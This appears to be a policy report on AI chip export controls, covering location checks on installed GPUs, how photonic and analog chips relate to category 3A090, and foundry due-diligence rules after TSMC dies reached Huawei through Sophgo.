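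Runs of this size matter little for a smuggling rule. They matter more for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a single unregistered group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level. Twenty groups working together would need about five weeks if each kept the same speed. Communication and lost work would lengthen that, but the limit on group size would no longer be enough to prevent the run. Inspectors would have to look for links between small sites as well as for large buildings.

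### Adding a location check to chips already sold

Whether an installed chip can run a location check depends mainly on its generation. Hopper is the oldest generation that Nvidia supports in Fleet Intelligence. The table shows what each generation could run, alongside Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales from early 2022 to October 2025.

| Generation | Share of Nvidia's computing power sold | What a software update could add |
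|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 56% | Fleet Intelligence with integrity checks, and signed replies to pings |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 41% | Fleet Intelligence without integrity checks; prototype location checks work on the H100 |
| Ampere (A100, A800) | 3% | No support in Fleet Intelligence, so the owner would have to rely on audits or attestations |

Hopper's share has fallen since then. Adding the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia was expected to make in 2026 would reduce it to about 14%. Most of the computing power that Nvidia has sold could therefore support a check without hardware changes. Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover gaming cards or other companies' chips.

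The check would give only a rough location. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia's method is about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address.

The owners of most of the computing power would be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. All five are American companies, so they could probably rely on attestations for their data centres abroad instead of updating the chips. Smaller foreign owners are harder cases, since they have no legal duty to update a chip they already have.

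Some owners would accept a check on their GPUs in exchange for the tools that come with it. Nvidia says its software can track power spikes and find hot spots before they cause damage. Converge Digest reports that the cloud company Lambda uses the software's alerts to catch failing chips across its Blackwell and Hopper machines. Lenders might also want a check, because cloud companies often borrow against their GPUs and a bank would like to know where its collateral is.

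Other owners would need a stronger reason, the most obvious being access to future supply. Nvidia could require customers to enrol their existing chips before it fills a new order, much as it now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. That would work only on companies that are still buying. Support contracts would give Nvidia some influence over the rest, though old drivers keep working without them.

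Commerce could also give owners a reason to upgrade older chips. The House Rules Committee text requires the Secretary to report any recommended changes to export controls that would allow more flexibility for products with mechanisms. If Commerce counted upgrades to older chips, a Malaysian company could improve its chances of getting a licence for new chips by enrolling its old ones. The text also lets the Secretary verify the ownership and location of a covered product that "has been exported", with no stated cut-off date. That wording might allow Commerce to ask about chips sold before the rule, but it does not clearly require the owner to install anything.

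Smugglers would refuse all of these offers, but their refusal would stand out only if most honest owners had enrolled. Some honest owners might decline because their servers have no internet connection or their government forbids foreign monitoring. Investigators could start with large groups of unenrolled H100s in countries on known smuggling routes and ask their owners for an inventory.

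## Photonic and analog chips

Ascends, old data-centre GPUs and gaming cards all do digital arithmetic, so officials can rate them by total processing performance (TPP). Photonic chips represent numbers as light, and analog chips represent them as voltages and currents. American export rules once explicitly covered both kinds, but since 2023 the main category has mentioned only chips with "digital processing units". A developer who could train a model on photonic chips might therefore legally avoid a tracking rule. For now the gap matters little, because no company appears to sell a photonic or analog chip that can train a large model.

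### How light or current multiplies a matrix

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights (the model's parameters). Each output is a sum of products:

output = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …

A digital chip calculates every product separately and adds them up. A photonic core can produce the whole sum in one pass. One common design works like this:

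1. Digital memory supplies the inputs, and converters turn each one into a voltage.
2. The voltages set the brightness of laser beams, one for each input.
3. Each beam passes through a component that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight.
4. A detector collects the beams for one output and produces a current proportional to their total brightness.
5. Another converter turns the current back into a digital number.

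Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.4 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The first beam starts at 80% brightness and keeps half of it, which leaves 40%. The second starts at 40% and keeps a quarter, which leaves 10%. The detector measures the total, 50%, which matches the correct weighted sum of 0.5.

An analog in-memory chip does the same with electricity, inside the memory that stores the weights:

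1. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it.
2. Converters apply the inputs as voltages to the rows of a grid of cells.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, which does the multiplication.
4. The currents from a column of cells meet on one wire and add up.
5. A converter turns the total into a digital number.

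The multiplication uses very little energy, but the converters use a good deal. A grid with *n* rows and *n* columns does *n*² multiplications for about 2*n* conversions, so the number of multiplications per conversion rises from 32 with 64 rows to 512 with 1,024 rows. This explains why, in a modelling study summarised in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), optical hardware saved energy mainly when the model and the batch of work were large.

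### Why precision is limited

Light arrives as individual photons, and their number fluctuates at random. If a detector expects N photons, the typical error is √N, or 1/√N of the total. To tell apart the 2ᵇ brightness levels of a *b*-bit number, the error has to be smaller than one level:

1/√N ≤ 1/2ᵇ, so N ≥ 4ᵇ

An 8-bit result therefore needs about 65,000 photons and a 16-bit result about 4.3 billion. Each extra bit needs four times as much light.

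In designs where light crosses many components in a row, larger grids lose more of it. If each column of components loses 0.2 decibels, or about 5% of the light, 5% of the original beam remains after 64 columns and 0.3% after 128. The designer has to choose between a small grid, which wastes energy on conversion, and a large one, which needs a stronger laser or gives noisier results. In-memory chips have a different problem. Their cells vary from one to the next, and the cells' conductance drifts over time.

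Engineers can recover precision by splitting a number into pieces and making several passes, but this slows the computation. In 2025, researchers at Peking University reached 24-bit precision on an analog memory chip by repeatedly correcting rough answers. They solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices, whereas a language model's matrices have thousands of rows and columns.

Training a model demands more of the hardware than running it. Each step changes the weights by tiny amounts, which noise in analog circuits can swamp. Digital chips can train at 8 bits partly because their floating-point formats rescale for large and small numbers and they keep running totals at higher precision. Training also rewrites the weights at every step. Flash memory, which some analog chips use, typically wears out after about 100,000 rewrites, while Meta planned 1.2 million training steps for its largest Llama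 3 model.

### The digital parts that remain

A photonic chip has no good way to store numbers as light, so it has to read its weights from ordinary memory. It also relies on digital circuits to correct errors, schedule work and apply the non-linear functions between matrix multiplications. Faster multiplication helps little when the chip is mostly waiting for memory. In the earlier example of an Ascend 950DT serving one user, an infinitely fast optical core would have saved less than 1% of the time.

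An in-memory chip avoids this delay because the weights stay where the arithmetic happens, but it needs a cell for every piece of every weight. In 2023, IBM researchers spread a speech model with 45 million weights over more than 140 million cells on five chips. With the same number of cells per weight, Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would fill about 140,000 of those chips. In-memory chips are also poorly suited to some parts of a language model. The attention step, which relates each word to the others, multiplies two matrices that both change with every prompt, so the chip has to keep rewriting its cells or use digital circuits instead.

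### Photonic links replace no GPU

Much of the investment in photonics goes to links rather than computing. Photonic links carry data between chips through optical fibre instead of copper, and the GPUs still do all the arithmetic. According to *Lightelligence IPO Surges 383% in Hong Kong Debut* (Chen, 2026), Nvidia has committed at least $6.5 billion to photonics companies since March 2026, with a focus on network switches.

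Start-ups are also favoring optical links and switches over photonic accelerators. The American company Lightmatter develops both a photonic accelerator, Envise, and a photonic link, Passage, but its recent products are overwhelmingly links, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The British company Salience Labs raised $125 million for optical switches in October (Stanciuc 2026, *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California*). The quantum computing company PsiQuantum has used its optical components to build a laboratory prototype of a switch for GPU networks, with eight ports compared with 136 on Google's mirror-based switches (Downing 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

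An optical switch does not help a buyer avoid tracking, because the buyer still needs processors for it to connect. Better optical links make weak processors more useful, however. Huawei's CloudMatrix system already depends on optical links, so for the next few years photonics will probably help substitution more by improving Chinese digital clusters than by replacing digital chips.

### What photonic and analog chips have done

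Researchers have run real AI models on these chips, but mostly small ones. The table lists some of the better-known results.

| Chip | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT photonic chip, 2017 | Recognising spoken vowels | 77% accuracy, against 92% on a digital computer |
| IBM analog memory chips, 2023 | Transcribing speech with 45 million weights | Close to digital accuracy, at up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt |
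| Tsinghua University's Taichi, a photonic chip, 2024 | Sorting handwritten characters into 1,623 classes | 92% accuracy, at 160 trillion operations per second per watt |
| Lightmatter photonic processor, 2025 | Running established image and language models | Close to digital accuracy, at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second |

*Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* (2025) lists other results on standard tests. Different photonic chips scored 86%, 87% and 96% on recognizing handwritten digits. A small digital network easily scores above 99% on the same test.

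Energy claims for photonic and analog chips often leave out memory, lasers or converters. Lightmatter's figures are more useful than most because they cover a working processor, which used about 80 watts including its laser light. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, or 0.6 if Lightmatter counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Nvidia's H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at its rated power and peak speed. IBM's chip looked very efficient in 2023, but Nvidia's B300 now does about 10 trillion operations per second per watt at 4 bits, according to its specifications.

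#### Products on sale

The German company Q.ANT is among the closest to selling photonic computing for AI. On 17 November 2026 it presented the NPU Gen 2+, a new processor that can do Fourier transforms in light (Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*). A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and some language models use it in place of other operations. Q.ANT demonstrated a language model running on the photonic processor and an AMD GPU together. According to Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, commercial systems that combine two generations of the processor are due in the second half of 2027.

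A hybrid of this kind only partly replaces the GPU. If a photonic chip does half of a job instantly, the job finishes at most twice as fast, because the GPU still has to do the other half. A buyer trying to avoid a tracking rule would also still need a GPU, which might carry the governance mechanism.

Lightelligence, which has roots in the MIT work of 2017, raised 2.53 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $320 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, according to Chen. Its published photonic processor multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix a billion times a second and solved optimisation puzzles with very short delays. At 8 bits, that speed gives a TPP of about 66, so it would take more than 70 such cores to reach the 4,800 threshold of the main export category. The company also sells optical links, so investors' interest in it is weak evidence that its chips can replace GPUs.

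Analog companies have mostly aimed at smaller machines. In 2025 EnCharge AI, an American start-up, announced a laptop and workstation chip that does more than 200 trillion operations per second. Its customers want to run trained models on little power, the task that suits analog hardware best.

#### Training with light

A few groups have trained models on photonic hardware. *Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* reports that one chip, trained on its own hardware, reached 96% accuracy at telling two kinds of image apart and 94% on four handwritten digits. In 2024, Tsinghua researchers trained optical networks with millions of parameters by sending light only forwards through the system, which avoids the need for an exact digital model of the optics. Leading language models have hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters, and no public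 result shows a photonic or analog system training one.

### How the export rules lost their analog clause

The first version of category 3A090, from October 2022, covered chips with analog or multi-level computing units if their speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8, was at least 4,800 and they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Federal Register, 2022). The listed units included processors that use photonics and memristors, a type of analog memory cell.

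BIS (2023) replaced the 2022 test, which had an analog clause, with a simpler one for chips that have "one or more digital processing units". Exporters had complained that they could not tell what counted as an operation. BIS considered writing a guide but simplified the text instead. It described the new limits as an expansion of the control, so dropping the analog clause looks more like a side effect than a decision to release analog chips.

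The word "digital" was still there on 12 August 2026, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the rules. An exporter could read the test in two ways:

- **Narrow:** only the digital units' speed counts, so an optical or analog core adds nothing to a chip's TPP.
- **Broad:** a chip needs just one digital unit to qualify, after which every processing unit on it counts towards the total, including the optical ones.

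The broad reading has some support in the technical notes, where the Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP as a sum "over all processing units on the integrated circuit". The notes also list in-memory processors as an example of what the category covers, although some of those are fully digital. For the narrow reading, a lawyer could point to 3A991, a lightly controlled category for slower chips. That category has no "digital" condition and covers any chip that does at least 8 trillion operations per second. Since practical photonic chips have digital circuits on board or beside them, the choice of reading decides most cases.

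Other entries in the same list reach some of these chips anyway.

| Entry | What it controls | Does the Chip Security Act list it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4A004 | "Optical computers" and "neural computers", at any speed | Only if the computer also contains a chip above the 3A090 limits |
| 4A090 | Computers, including analog ones, that contain a chip above the 3A090 limits | Yes |
| 3A001.a.6 | Optical signal-processing chips with a laser, a detector and light channels on board | No |
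| 3A001.a.14 | Chips that convert analog signals to digital at high speed and then store or process them | No |

The last entry could matter because photonic computing depends on fast converters. Its limit for 8-bit conversion is 1.3 billion samples per second, so a core running at 2 billion would exceed it, but one running at 1 billion would not. The optical-computer entry has no speed limit, but it applies only to machines whose logic consists of directly coupled optical devices, so it may not cover a hybrid that converts every result back to electricity. An American company could therefore need a licence to send a photonic computer to China but have no duty to track it.

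### How to count an analog core

Even on the broad reading, an exporter has to calculate the chip's TPP, which depends on the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. A beam of light has no bit length, so the exporter would have to use the precision of the converter that set the beam's brightness, or the precision of the weight.

The choice can change the result by a factor of eight. Suppose an in-memory chip has 100 cores, each a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell holds 4 bits of a weight, and the chip feeds in the inputs one bit at a time, 100 million times a second.

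| Way of counting | Multiply-accumulates per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pulse through every cell | 655 trillion | 4 | 5,243 |
| Complete 8-bit multiplications, each using two cells and eight pulses | 41 trillion | 8 | 655 |

The first method puts the chip above the 4,800 threshold, and the second puts it far below. The requirement to use the highest TPP supports the first method, but the technical notes give worked examples only for digital arithmetic. BIS's 2022 method avoided the problem by multiplying by 8 regardless of precision. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the chip.

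Peak speed is also a poor measure of what an analog chip can do. In 2023 Tsinghua researchers reported 4.6 quadrillion operations per second for ACCEL, a chip that combines light and analog electronics. Under the 2022 formula its score would be 36,800, more than twice the H100's TPP, though the rule would have exempted a chip without fast links. The researchers tested ACCEL on tasks such as sorting photographs into three classes. A rule that counted analog operations the same as digital ones could cover laboratory image sensors without measuring whether a chip can train AI models.

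The rule also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, but it counts only the area of silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Photonic circuits usually come from older processes. If their area is excluded but their operations count towards TPP, the chip's performance density is higher and the chip is more likely to be covered.

### What "functionally equivalent" would add

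In the House Rules Committee text, the Chip Security Act's catch-all for "functionally equivalent" items does not require them to be digital. Commerce could therefore use it to cover a photonic data-centre accelerator without first amending 3A090. It could avoid the argument over bit length by comparing the chip with a GPU on a common task, for example by timing how long each takes to train the same model to the same accuracy.

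The phrase is undefined, however, and a company could challenge a broad reading in court. Commerce could defend that reading more easily if it specified in its regulations how it would test for equivalence. It could also restore an analog clause to 3A090, which would give exporters a number to check before they ship.

Adding a governance mechanism should be relatively easy, because the digital controller in a photonic system could hold a signing key and answer a ping much as a GPU does. The owner of a system without a key would have to rely on audits or attestations.

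Even under a new definition, Tsinghua's chips and Q.ANT's processors would fall outside the duty's jurisdiction because, like Huawei's chips, they come from outside the United States.

### Why digital start-ups are no escape

Some digital accelerators are designed very differently from GPUs. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, and Groq's chip stores data in fast on-chip memory instead of separate memory stacks. Neither design avoids 3A090, because the category depends on performance and covers processors of any layout.

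| Chip | Peak speed | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first-generation chip | 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits | 6,000 | 1.25 |
| SambaNova SN40L | 638 trillion at 16 bits | 10,208 | 2.1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 trillion advertised; 12,500 trillion assumed here, at 16 bits | 200,000 | 42 |

The Cerebras row assumes a tenth of the advertised speed because the company's figure appears to include gains from skipping zeros, which TPP excludes. The chip is far above the threshold at either speed. Cerebras told investors in 2024 that it needed export licences to deliver systems to G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Because these companies sell to data centres, the Act would treat their exports like Nvidia's.

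A digital chip can also fall outside 3A090 by being slow. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory and computing close together, does about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second on an 800-square-millimetre chip. Its TPP of 1,600 gives it a performance density of 2, which is too low for either tier of 3A090. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that it has up to five times the H100's energy efficiency on image tasks. NorthPole only runs trained models, so it is an alternative for some serving work but not for training.

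### When these chips could matter for training

Photonic and analog chips are unlikely to affect the training of leading models before about 2030. Q.ANT's first combined systems, due in late 2027, are for running models rather than training them. A training product would then need more precise hardware, software that developers trust, and factories able to supply tens of thousands of units. AI tools may speed up design, but they won't remove the need for fast memory, which is already the main limit on Huawei's output.

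Inference could move to photonic chips sooner than training. Companies that only run models are also the most likely to consider Huawei's Ascend chips, and a photonic accelerator that cut their electricity bills might appeal to them whether or not they objected to having their chips tracked.

The best early sign would be a complete training run of a language model with at least a billion parameters, with photonic or analog hardware doing most of the arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes. The developers would need to match a digital run's accuracy and report the energy used by the whole system, including lasers, converters and memory. An entry in MLPerf Training would be especially convincing because this industry benchmark measures how long systems take to reach a set accuracy on a fixed task. A billion-parameter model would still have only a thousandth as many parameters as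 LongCat-2.0, so Commerce would probably have a few years to rewrite its definition.

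## Enforcing the rule at the chip factory

Requiring chip factories to refuse orders for AI chips without a governance mechanism could affect designers in many countries because few factories can make the most advanced chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that an Intel executive told Congress in April 2026 that Taiwan makes more than 90% of advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data.

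The United States already enforces some of its export controls at the chip factory. BIS (2025) issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025, and experience since then shows what a factory can and cannot check. The rule applies even to TSMC in Taiwan because, according to BIS, making advanced chips requires American software and tools.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

American sanctions have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had supplied to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company through which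 Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024.

TSMC had relied largely on what its customer told it. Under the guidance at the time, a foundry had to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later found two weaknesses in that test. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the export limits, and a customer can order modest dies and then pay another company to combine them into a powerful chip.

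In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive goods subject to US export controls. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion. The clearest consequence so far has been the foundry rule, which BIS tightened in November 2026.

### A chip is controlled until somebody shows otherwise

The rule reverses the burden of proof. Previously a foundry could ship a chip unless it had reason to think that the chip fell under category 3A090. Now it has to assume that every advanced logic chip does, and that the chip is for data centres. As BIS wrote the rule in January 2025, the foundry works through these steps:

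1. It checks the manufacturing process. The presumption applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and to any with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. (Node names are labels for generations of technology and no longer describe a measurement on the chip.)
2. It checks the designer. If BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the foundry can accept a data sheet showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
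3. If the designer has neither status, the foundry checks who will package the chip. Packaging means mounting the dies on a base, connecting them to each other and to memory, and sealing the result. A foundry that does this itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, can clear the chip by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. If another company does the packaging, that company can give the same attestation, provided that BIS has approved it.
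5. If nobody can give an acceptable attestation, the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled and get a licence where the rules require one.

The first lists included 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packagers, among them TSMC itself. Authorised designers, whose status is more provisional, must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS lists as a partner, and no parent company in China or another restricted destination. They also agree that the foundry will send BIS a quarterly report on the chips it makes for them, with product names and quantities. The foundry fills in a form on each of these designers and looks for warning signs, such as a shipping company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

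BIS chose the process and the transistor count because companies can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows which dies went into the package. TPP is harder to check because it depends on how the circuits work together.

### Thirty billion transistors as an area of silicon

A foundry does not have to count transistors one by one. In the version of the rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security in February 2025, it can multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre:

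approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area

This estimate is usually higher than the true transistor count, since no real design packs every part of the die as tightly as possible. If the estimate is under the threshold, the true count almost certainly is too. If it is slightly over, the foundry can run standard software on the design file to get a better estimate.

Dividing the 30-billion-transistor limit by a process's transistor density converts it to an area. The area is about 134 square millimetres at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, and about 265 square millimetres at 113 million, the density of SMIC's best process in mass production. The limit is higher in some later years for chips without HBM.

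| Limit for the whole package | Area at 224 million per mm² | Area at 113 million per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion transistors | 134 mm² | 265 mm² |
| 35 billion, without HBM, for shipments in 2027 | 156 mm² | 310 mm² |
| 40 billion, without HBM, for shipments from 2029 | 179 mm² | 354 mm² |

The text gives no higher limit for 2028, which is probably a drafting error. Read literally, it would raise the limit in 2027, lower it to 30 billion in 2028 and then raise it again.

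The transistor count works well for large GPUs. Nvidia's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres on a process that fits about 138 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the formula gives about 112 billion. The true number is 80 billion, but both are far above the threshold. The dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo were also large, at 665 square millimetres. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the formula gives about 60 billion. If the rule had been in force, Sophgo's order would have exceeded the threshold by a factor of two.

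Small dies are harder to judge because designers can combine them. BIS (2023) defines a chiplet as a tiny integrated circuit that does part of a larger chip's work and is meant to be joined to others in one package. A chiplet of 60 square millimetres at the higher density has about 13 billion transistors. Two in a package have about 27 billion and pass, but three have about 40 billion and fail. The foundry sees only the chiplets, so the rule applies the limit to the finished package, and BIS accepts the count only from the company that assembles it, if BIS trusts that company.

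The presumption does not apply to many photonic dies, because they are made on processes much older than 16 nanometres and contain few transistors or none. The electronics beside them may still bring the package under the rule. Lightmatter's 2025 photonic processor includes digital control chips made on a 12-nanometre process and has about 50 billion transistors in total. If an unapproved designer ordered the same package, the foundry would have to presume that it was controlled. A designer could avoid this by making the control chips on a 28-nanometre process, but those chips would be slower and use more power.

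A chip can also pass the transistor count while exceeding the performance limit. Groq's first-generation accelerator has a TPP of 6,000, above the 4,800 threshold, but only about 26.8 billion transistors. Passing the count removes the presumption that the chip falls under 3A090, but the chip is still covered, and a foundry that knew its real speed would need a licence wherever the export rules require one. A dishonest customer might still get a similar design past the foundry's checks.

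### Delays and the November 2026 amendment

BIS planned to make authorised designers apply for full approval by 13 April 2026, after which their status would last only 180 days from application. A week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A company that applies on the last day would therefore keep its status until 29 June 2027.

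BIS said the extra eight months would give companies time to apply and the agency time to process the applications. S&P Global reported that some observers took this as an admission that BIS had fallen behind. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the agency, said the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

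A second problem arose in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing to which the foundry rule referred. Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote that this had fuelled uncertainty about whether the government would enforce the foundry rule. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that a foundry might conclude it could ship bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Many chip companies had apparently kept following the stricter reading anyway.

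Two senators had already raised the worry about designers outside China. According to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026), they asked the administration in June to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) dealt with much of this on 19 November. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the foundry presumption, but left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the change applies to chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised. The routes still open to them depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

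The effect in Taiwan was quick. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Before the change, TSMC could examine some Chinese designs and clear those that fell below the limits. Some Chinese AI chip designers had access to its 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect.

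TSMC will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips for these customers if the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, released in 2015, had 8 billion transistors, a tenth as many as the H100, so these customers could not build a competitive training chip on these older processes.

TSMC also has to find out who is behind each order. Its new guidance calls for checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Europe, Japan and the United States. Sophgo's orders might have failed such checks, although front companies are set up to hide the real customer.

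### Making a mechanism the condition

Officials could adapt this system to require foundries to get a licence for any advanced AI chip without a governance mechanism. The Chip Security Act does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to place such a duty on foundries that did not design the chip. But the Secretary would keep the powers behind the 2025 foundry rule and could try to use them.

The drafters had some reason to leave foundries out. Nvidia writes its chips' firmware, knows its customers and can update the software later, whereas TSMC delivers the dies and may never learn who bought the finished product. But assurances from designers who want to avoid the rule are the least reliable, and a foundry could refuse their orders.

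A foundry can judge the size of a chip much more easily than it can judge whether the chip carries a working mechanism.

| What officials would want to know | Could the foundry tell? |
|---|---|
| Which process the chip uses | Yes, immediately |
| How large the die is and roughly how many transistors it has | Yes |
| How fast the chip is | Only with difficulty, even with the design file |
| Whether the design contains a security circuit | Yes, if it is a standard circuit that the foundry can recognise |
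| Whether the circuit works and holds a secret key | Only if somebody powers up the chip |
| Whether the owner will leave the tracking software running | No |

The design file gives the foundry the shapes to print on each layer of silicon, but does not describe what the circuits do. BIS notes that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's file, since it contains the customer's most valuable secrets. A designer might worry that a foundry allowed to search it for a security circuit would learn the customer's other secrets.

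A standard circuit would solve part of this problem. Chip designers already buy ready-made blocks for common functions, and foundries insert some of them into customers' layouts before production. If BIS approved a particular security block, TSMC could insert it or search for its known shape without studying the rest of the design. Either method would prove the block was present, but a designer could leave it unconnected.

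If every vendor used a standard block, a single flaw could affect all their chips. BIS could reduce this risk by approving several designs, but foundries would then have to recognise each one and keep up with new versions.

#### Testing the finished chip

Testing the working chip would give better evidence than searching its layout. Manufacturers already power up each chip on a test machine before sale, and this is a natural time to install the secret key. The machine could then run the same exchange as a location ping, but without timing it. This would add very little time to the test.

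Deciding who runs the machine is harder. Designers write most of the test programmes, so they could run the tests cheaply, but a designer that wanted to cheat would be testing its own chips. An approved packager that also tests chips would be more independent, although it depends on the designer for business. A government could use its own laboratory or a private one, as BIS does for H200 sales to China.

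Sampling works well against a designer who leaves the mechanism out of every chip, because testing one chip would reveal the omission, but less well against a designer who leaves it out of only a few. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 had no working mechanism, a laboratory would have to test about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Even a perfect test would show only that the chip could answer a ping on the day it left the factory. The owner could later disconnect it or refuse to install the software. A factory condition would therefore ensure that chips could report, but a separate rule would have to require owners to let them.

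#### Which chips a factory condition would add

The rule would help most with chips from companies that American law otherwise struggles to reach. A start-up in Singapore that designed its own accelerator and had TSMC make it would face the same condition as Nvidia. So would Chinese designers, though the November amendment already shuts most of them out of TSMC's advanced processes.

Officials would have to decide whether to cover gaming cards. The RTX 4090's processor has about 76 billion transistors, so a condition based only on transistor count would cover it unless officials exempted chips marketed for gaming.

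The rule would be legally difficult to apply to chips for American data centres. The dies often go first to a packager in Taiwan or elsewhere in Asia, and export law might apply at that step. But a chip that TSMC made and packaged in Arizona for a buyer in Virginia would never cross a border, so Congress would have to pass a domestic law to cover it.

### Packaging and memory as checkpoints

The packager is better placed than the foundry for some checks, because it can see how many dies and memory stacks go into each product. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told BIS that only the packager can confirm the transistor count, and that a company offering only test services cannot. If chips carried a governance mechanism, a testing company could easily check that a chip signs a message, but a packager could not do so without powering up the chip.

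BIS approved no Chinese packagers in 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, advises Chinese designers to use approved packagers from other countries. It also cites reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders for packaging in China, even at sites owned by approved companies. A foundry under pressure from regulators may therefore go further than the rule requires. If a rule required chips to carry a governance mechanism, the foundry might refuse any unfamiliar design.

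Inspectors could also use data from memory suppliers to estimate how many chips a packager makes. Only three companies outside China make HBM in quantity, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and each type of accelerator uses a fixed number of stacks. A packager that buys 800,000 stacks for an accelerator that uses eight should deliver about 100,000 finished chips, minus some for breakage. If only 80,000 pass the signature test, inspectors would know to look for the other 160,000 stacks or the 20,000 chips that contain them.

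A stricter version would forbid suppliers from selling HBM for any design that BIS had not registered. This would work best for new production, because buyers with warning can stockpile large amounts, as China did in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses smuggled memory, so suppliers would also have to check the distributors that buy from them.

Some AI chips don't need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Groq's chip stores data on the chip itself, and half of the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 use slower memory. Most of these chips are for running models, so a check for HBM would cover most of the chips developers use for large training runs but miss many of the others.

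### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association accepted the purpose of the foundry rule but thought it covered too many harmless chips. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which would take up about 45 square millimetres at a density of 224 million transistors per square millimetre. A mechanism rule would probably need a similar exemption, since a small chip without HBM or fast links to other chips is of little use for training. The CSIS commentary similarly notes that a 16-nanometre chip unrelated to AI can lose its export route if nobody can provide an acceptable attestation.

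Prototypes raised another problem. Designers often split the cost of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many dies at once, and a single design may yield a few hundred dies. The association wanted an exemption or, failing that, a limit of 600 dies or ten wafers per customer on each shared run. An RTX 4060 has about 19 billion transistors and a TPP of about 970, so a similar chip at the 30-billion-transistor threshold would have a TPP of about 1,500, roughly a tenth of an H100's. Six hundred of those would equal about 60 H100s, which hardly matters for smuggling but is nearly four times the limit on unregistered groups of chips in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

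The association also pointed out that the attestation requirement is circular when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies, but the packager cannot examine a finished package until it has received them, so it can only vouch for the planned design. A condition requiring a governance mechanism would have the same problem, because a chip cannot sign a message until it has been packaged and powered. BIS could allow foundries to ship to approved packagers provisionally and apply the condition when the finished chip leaves the packager.

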